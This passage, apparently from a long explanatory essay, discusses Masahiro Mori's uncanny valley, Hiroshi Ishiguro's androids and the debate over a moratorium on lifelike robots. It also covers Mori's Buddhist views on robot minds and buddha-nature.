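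Paré and Grimaud were well placed to ask about them, as both had worked with Ishiguro's laboratory. Paré came close to doing so when he asked what Mori thought of new robots whose precise movements give facial expressions to bodies that otherwise seem dead. Mori answered that some were in the valley and others seemed to have left it already, but he did not say which. He added later that Asimo was much easier to look at than most robots with human faces, because one could look at it without repulsion. When Paré asked where the repulsion came from, Mori laughed and said that it was his theory but that he could not explain it.

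Paré also brought up CB2, a robot from Osaka University, where Ishiguro is a professor. It looks like a baby, and Mori said he did not like it much. CB2 is not a Geminoid, so we can't tell from this what Mori thought of Ishiguro's doubles. He gives no opinion of them in the published conversation. A writer who calls him a critic of the Geminoids is inferring that from his general advice.

That advice hardly changed in his later years. Tokyo Tech reports that in 2017, when he was 90, he told CNN that Asimo avoids the valley by not having a humanlike face. Hui Jiang of Sun Yat-sen University published an interview with him in 2020. *The Blurring of the Boundaries between Humans and Robots* (Jiang, Cheng and Ishiguro, 2022) summarizes his position in that interview as "robots need not look highly humanlike." "Need not" is milder than the "should be different" of 2012, but it is the paper's wording,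 so it is weak evidence that he had softened.

### The case for androids

The best argument for androids is that people's sensitivity to their faults, which worried Mori, makes them useful for research. In *Androids as an Experimental Apparatus*, a draft from about 2005, MacDorman pointed out that people notice small faults in an android that they would overlook in a mechanical-looking robot. This makes an android a sensitive instrument for finding out which kinds of behavior people perceive as human. A researcher can vary one detail of its behavior precisely and keep the rest the same, which a human actor can hardly do, and an android is physically present, unlike an animated character. The eerie feeling is also useful, because it is a sign that the android has broken an expectation people have of humans.

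MacDorman and Ishiguro developed this argument in a 2006 paper on the "uncanny advantage" of androids. Saygin's brain-imaging studies are a good example of the method.

An experiment in MacDorman's draft shows how careful researchers have to be with this instrument. To test whether an uncanny android reminds people of death, he recruited 63 volunteers through an online gaming site and showed 31 of them a picture of an android and the other 32 a picture of a young woman. Everyone then rated two politicians and two foreign students on nine-point scales. Those who had seen the android liked a charismatic politician more (5.77 against 4.84) and a student who criticized their country less (4.03 against 4.88). Earlier studies had found similar shifts in people who had just been reminded of death. But the android in the picture was switched off and detached from the rest of its body, with its eyes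 turned up, so the result may apply more to broken androids than to working ones.

Ishiguro has a broader reason for building them. He told Jiang and colleagues that the brain sciences, which work from the bottom up, struggle with emotion, consciousness and social relationships. Engineers who simulate these in a robot may get hints about how they work in people. His own double has also led to findings about its operators. In Synced's *Japanese Scientist Insists His Robot Twin Is Not Creepy*, he describes a test in which somebody stuck a syringe into an android while its operator watched on a monitor. Operators usually had a strong feeling that they were being injected themselves, and their palms sweated. He does not mention a comparison with a mechanical-looking robot, so it is unclear how much the android's realism contributed.

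Mori and Ishiguro both thought that robotics could teach people about themselves. Mori told Paré and Grimaud that a robot is an imitation of a human being, that engineers must understand people before they design a robot, and that building robots makes engineers realize how complex people are. The two men differed over whether a robot needs to look like a person, though Ishiguro has partly conceded the point. He told Synced that robots need to be only "minimally humanlike," and that conversation and interaction matter more than appearance or movement.

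Ishiguro was responding to a ranking on an IEEE website that had put his Telenoid first among the creepiest robots and his own robot double ninth. He thought that people had judged the robots from pictures and would not find Telenoid creepy if they talked to it. This is also a fair complaint about much of the research on the uncanny valley, which relies on pictures too. However, people who choose to spend time with a Telenoid may be the ones who minded it least.

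Ishiguro, too, attributes the valley to mismatches in appearance, speech or movement. A builder can therefore reduce the risk by giving the android a narrower task, which raises p in the numerical example. His example is ERICA, a conversational android that he says has crossed the valley, but only for particular situations and purposes.

Robertson defends androids differently, arguing that the eerie feeling would last only a second or two, so nobody need avoid androids because of it. She cites an experiment by Ishiguro and his colleagues in which people took about two seconds to realize that an android making slight changes of posture was not human. But the experiment measured how long people took to recognize the android, not how long their unease lasted, and in Mori's story of the handshake, the eerie feeling begins at recognition. People may well get used to androids over time, as MacDorman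 also expected in his draft, but the two-second result is not evidence for that.

### Should robots be able to pass for people?

Ishiguro told Jiang and Cheng that blurring the boundary between humans and robots is "a good thing." He argued that the boundary was never sharp, because nobody has a scientific definition of a human being and people have always extended their abilities through technology, from artificial limbs to cars and vaccines. In his view, robots continue this process. He expects people to one day accept robots as human beings, give them some rights and live in harmony with what he calls a new species. Nautilus' *How Human Is Human?* (2026) reports that he has been making humanlike robots for more than 20 years.

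His argument does not fully support its conclusion. People's dependence on technology is a reason to build robots, but not to give them human faces. Cars extend what people can do without looking human, and so do the eyeglasses that Mori praised in 1970.

In *The Aesthetics of Humanoid Robot Design*, Litwack (2025), a philosopher and psychotherapist, fears what Ishiguro welcomes. He proposes a one- to two-year international moratorium on making and distributing androids that are difficult to distinguish from people, to allow time for public consultation, research and work on new policies. He admits that such robots impress him, but he thinks they will distort people's emotional and moral judgments.

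Much of his case concerns deception. He cites the roboticist Alan Winfield, who considers it unethical to build a robot that looks human but is not much smarter than a washing machine. He also cites Joanna Bryson, who warns that democracy would mean nothing if AI programs were citizens, because somebody could buy and sell more of them than there are humans. Litwack adds that as androids become better at communicating, people will have reasonable doubts about whether the androids are conscious and will disagree about which ones count as persons.

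Mori's first reason was that an android might fail to pass for a person. Litwack worries that one might pass, so his argument grows stronger as better androids reduce the risk that concerned Mori. Litwack's view is closer to Mori's second reason, but he wants governments to act on it, whereas Mori was content to let other people build androids even though he would not.

A moratorium on realistic bodies may also leave part of the problem unaddressed. Bryson warns about software that anyone can copy, and that software is just as easy to copy without a face. Litwack relies mainly on other scholars' arguments and presents no study of people harmed by a realistic android. He also quotes a milder principle from the designer Don Norman, who sees no moral problem as long as there is no deception. Under that principle, Ishiguro could keep using a Geminoid in his laboratory if he told people what it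 was, but a company could not pass one off as a human receptionist.

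## What did Mori say about the mind, Buddhism and the purpose of robotics?

Ishiguro expects people to accept robots as human beings one day. Mori doubted that a robot could have a mind, but he believed that every robot has Buddha-nature.

### Can anyone build a mind?

Kageki asked Mori about Rodney Brooks, a former MIT professor and founder of Heartland Robotics, who thinks that humans are machines and that engineers can build them. Mori answered, "I don't know." He agreed that some aspects of humans are like machines, but he could not account for the mind. He said nobody can explain whether an object can have a mind, or whether one will form when computers become precise enough. He wondered if a computer would one day feel that it was in a bad mood or disliked somebody. His late friend Ichiro Kato, a pioneer of humanoid robots at Waseda University, had believed that the mind can be created.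 "I don't think so," Mori said, because "we really don't know what the mind essentially is."

In the same answer he called this a problem that "humans will never be able to solve," which is a much stronger claim than "I don't know." His reason supports only the weaker claim. If nobody knows what a mind is, people should be wary of anyone who claims to have built one, because it is unclear what they should check for. But present ignorance does not show that the question will stay open forever or that building a mind is impossible. People made fire for thousands of years before chemists could explain it, and an engineer might produce a mind without understanding it. "I don't think so" makes most sense as a hunch, which Mori could hold while admitting that he did not know.

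On other occasions Mori came closer to Brooks's view. When Paré asked him in 2009 whether robots should be more polite than people, he replied that this was simply a matter of programming, since a robot cannot disobey its program as a person can disobey learned rules. Schodt (2020), in *The Metaphysical Can Opener*, recalls Mori telling him in 1986 that "to learn the Buddhist way is to perceive oneself as a robot." Kimura, in *Hybridity of Robotics and Buddhism*, cites a 2014 book in which Mori described an animal as a machine without any space in it. These remarks are compatible with his doubt that machinery explains moods and dislikes.

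### Why he would not define a robot

When Kageki asked Mori to define a robot, Mori said that it was like defining Mount Fuji. Anyone can draw a line where a steep hill rises suddenly from flat land, but Mount Fuji rises so gradually that there is no obvious place for the line. Asimo is near the peak, so everybody calls it a robot, but a dishwasher, which also works automatically, is somewhere on the lower slopes.

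The comparison shows that the boundary is vague, though the word remains useful because some cases are clear. A lawmaker who needs a line can still choose one, as long as everyone understands that it was chosen, not discovered. Ishiguro made a similar point about the boundary between humans and robots and concluded that blurring it was good, but Mori did not want to blur it. He could think that categories blend gradually into each other and still want robots to be different from people.

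He had reasoned this way for decades. In a passage from his book *The Buddha in the Robot* (1974), which the Buddhist magazine Tricycle published in adapted form, Mori pointed out that on a globe the ocean surrounds the land and the land surrounds the ocean, and each is what it is because of the other. He applied the same idea to driving. He noticed that he had to move his hands and feet in particular ways to make the car go where he wanted, so in a sense the car was also driving him. He concluded that people cannot control a machine without letting it control them to some extent.

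### Technology and the Buddha's teachings

By 2011 Mori had lost interest in robot hardware. He told Kageki that it was improving, but that he had seen nothing he had not already imagined. Engineers were making progress with swarm robots, for example, but he had exhibited seven robots that moved as a swarm at the 1975 exposition in Okinawa, and he thought they were the first in the world. He was now working on the relationship between technology and the teachings of the Buddha. He said that engineers need to understand humans to develop robots, and that Buddhism is the best way to understand humans, especially the human mind. He added that technology is not all good, and that "we need to save technology from becoming negative."

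The first of these claims is truer of some robots than of others. Designing a robot that cares for sick people requires understanding patients, but an engineer can design a dishwasher without any theory of the mind, and Mori had just said that useful robots need not be humanoids. He gave no argument that Buddhism is a better way to understand the mind than, say, psychology. He also called the mind an insoluble problem and yet recommended Buddhism for understanding it. He may have meant a practical understanding, since people can learn to notice and calm their desires without knowing what a mind essentially is.

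Mori's interest in Buddhism grew out of his work. According to Kimura, he took to heart a criticism he heard as an engineering student, that engineers have no philosophy. He told Paré and Grimaud that he began to study Buddhism seriously only after he started building robots. In about 1970 he founded a think tank, the Mukta Institute, because he found the people around him too closed-minded. Its Sanskrit name stands for a Japanese word for freedom. One December its members decided that year-end parties were dull and went to a temple to meditate instead. The teacher asked whether people who called themselves a "free research institute" even knew what freedom was, and told them to study that first. Much of what Mori drew from Buddhism was a method for thinking flexibly. When Schodt interviewed him, Mori set fire to a marker pen and announced with delight that it was really a lamp.

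He gave Kageki no example of technology becoming negative, but his books contain several. In 1974 Mori described accidents and pollution as warnings that people had forgotten to respect the machines they had made. Kimura quotes another passage from that year, in which Mori wrote that machines multiply human power and that religion's job is to make people mature enough to control that power. *The Japanese Roboticist Masahiro Mori's Buddhist Inspired Concept of "The Uncanny Valley"* (Borody, 2013) describes a graph in *The Buddha in the Robot* that compares modern people's desires with a natural balance between desire and supply. Mori thought one desire ignites others, as in a bomb, until nothing can satisfy them.

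In a 2011 book, published the year he gave the interview, Mori recommended "stepping back." He feared that technology had become too closely tied to greed, and he wanted engineers to turn inward for a time, then return with a different kind of technology. One example was a boat that moves forward using a river's current instead of an engine.

The boat example makes the advice concrete, but a polluting factory is a very different problem. Mori's remedy begins with the engineer's state of mind, and a calm engineer may still work for a greedy company. According to Kimura, another difficulty is that most Japanese people now encounter Buddhism only at funerals, so it may not be able to play the role Mori gave it. Mori kept working on the subject. In June 2019, when Mori was 92, Marui interviewed him about engineering and Buddhist thought for Japanese television, and later published an annotated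 version of the interview (Marui, 2022).

### Do robots have buddha-nature?

Buddha-nature usually means the capacity to become a buddha, an awakened being. Mori claims in *The Buddha in the Robot* that robots have it, and Borody quotes his definition there as "the potential for attaining buddhahood." Mori also used the term more broadly. In the passage that Tricycle adapted, a young man asks him where in the body the buddha-nature is. Mori was not sure he understood this himself, and he was also puzzled about robots because he could not remember ever putting a buddha-nature into one. He concluded from the work of Dogen, a thirteenth-century Zen master, that buddha-nature is "the principle or law that moves everything" rather than a part like the heart or liver, and that it is present in rocks, rivers and bacteria as much as in people.

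He then argued that machines must have it too. The Buddha creates human beings, and human beings create machines, so the Buddha ultimately creates the machines. By "the Buddha" he meant emptiness, the Buddhist idea that nothing exists independently and everything arises from changing conditions. His example was a robot that looks for an electric socket when its batteries run low. It seems to move of its own free will, but its designer gave it this drive, just as the Buddha gave the designer a will. The argument will persuade only people who already accept that the Buddha creates human beings.

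This need not conflict with Mori's doubt about created minds. If buddha-nature is a law that moves everything, a robot has it in the same way as a rock, without needing a mind. Even the narrower definition does not require a mind. *Does AI Have Buddha-Nature?* points out that texts of Mahayana Buddhism, the branch that includes Zen, state that "insentient beings become buddhas." Mori used a thermostat and a heated room as an example "where mentality is not involved," and he described what the thermostat would think only "if it had a brain."

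A remark from March 2011 is harder to reconcile with his answer about Brooks. Borody quotes Mori telling The Japan Times that robots, plants, stones and humans "all have a spirit," so people can communicate with them. He said he thanked his chopsticks and they replied, "No problem!" Taken literally, this would mean that robots already have something like a mind. But chopsticks would have one too, so Mori can hardly have meant the same thing eight months later, when he wondered whether computers would ever have moods. The two statements are compatible if everything has a spirit but only some things have feelings, though Mori did not make that distinction to Kageki.

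In 2011 Mori had doubted that anyone could create a mind, but in his 2014 book he saw no reason to try. Kimura quotes him as writing that giving robots self-awareness would be needless meddling, because a robot is already enlightened and has no human delusions. Buddhists regard the separate self as an illusion, so an engineer who gave a robot a sense of self would be giving it an illusion that people meditate to overcome. However, calling both robots and people "enlightened" hides the difference between a robot without thoughts, which is free of delusion only as a stone is, and a person, who has to work to become free of it.

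Kimura admits that the statement puzzled him, and he concludes that he had not understood emptiness well enough. His own simplified reading is that Mori sees living things and robots as the same kind of thing at different levels of complexity. He also compares the uncanny valley to the theologian Rudolf Otto's account of the holy as something that both frightens and fascinates people, though he grants that Mori probably did not know Otto's work.

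Borody goes further beyond what Mori wrote. He finds a hidden message in the 1970 essay, that robots should embody compassion, and connects the essay's wooden hand with the Buddha of Compassion, though he concedes in a note that Mori does not describe the hand that way. He also calls Mori an advocate of transhumanism, the movement to transform human beings through technology. But the passages he quotes are about people mastering their desires, and Mori does not propose re-engineering anyone in them.

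### The statue above the healthy person

Mori connected Buddhism with the uncanny valley in his August 18 message to the 2005 workshop. The message, which MacDorman prints in full, contains two comments that each revise the 1970 graph.

The first is the comment about the calm faces of the dead. Mori granted that a dead face may be uncanny, because it loses its color and no longer blinks. He explained that it looks calm because the dead no longer face choices in which taking one thing means losing another. Living people face such choices constantly, and the strain shows in their faces. Borody takes him to mean that a corpse is no longer uncanny and is something to rejoice about, which overstates a comment about how dead people sometimes look.

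In the second comment, Mori put the face of a Buddhist statue above the healthy person. He called such a face "the artistic expression of the human ideal" and placed it "still farther to the right." His examples were the statues of Maitreya, the next buddha, at Koryu-ji in Kyoto and Chugu-ji in Nara, and the statue of Chandraprabha, a figure associated with moonlight, at Yakushi-ji in Nara. He found their faces elegant, dignified and beyond the worries of life.

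Mori admired the same calm in the statues and the dead. Paré asked why the statues were at the top of the curve when they were as motionless as corpses. Mori answered that their grace came from their whole bodies, and that they seemed to contain movement within their stillness. He also pointed out that they have no crease between the eyebrows, and he thought people's faces looked the same after meditation. If he was right, a figure's expression can matter more than whether it moves.

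Placing the statue farther to the right is a problem because the horizontal axis ended at 100 percent human likeness with the healthy person, and no statue can look more human than a human being. MacDorman proposes that Mori ranked figures by what they represent as well as by how closely they copy a body. A buddha is the ideal human, so the statue goes beyond an ordinary one. This also explains the positions of two Noh masks that had puzzled MacDorman in 2019, because one mask represents a human being and the other a ghost from hell. The graph in the French edition of Mori's essay, *La vallée de l’étrange*, has a similar extension, with the words "Plus humain qu'humain ?" ("More human than human?").

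MacDorman's reading fits Mori's placements better than physical likeness alone, but it makes the graph harder to test. A single axis cannot show both physical likeness and how human a character is, because the two can vary separately. A prosthetic hand closely copies a body part but represents no character, while a bunraku puppet represents a character without closely copying a body. The ratings could also be circular. Somebody who finds the ghost mask eerie may call it less human for that reason, and somebody moved by the statue may call it more than human, so the curve would always fit. Researchers could guard against this by asking one group how lifelike each figure looks, another how human its character is, and a third how it makes them feel. Experiments that measure only how humanlike a figure looks can test the 1970 curve, but not the version with the statue.

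Mori told Paré and Grimaud that the question of what it means for one thing to resemble another belongs to philosophy more than to robotics. He also did not treat the statues themselves as sacred. He told them about a priest in a poor temple who had no firewood on a cold winter's day and chopped up a statue of the Buddha to warm a freezing traveler. When Paré asked whether one could also take a robot apart in case of need, Mori laughed and said yes.
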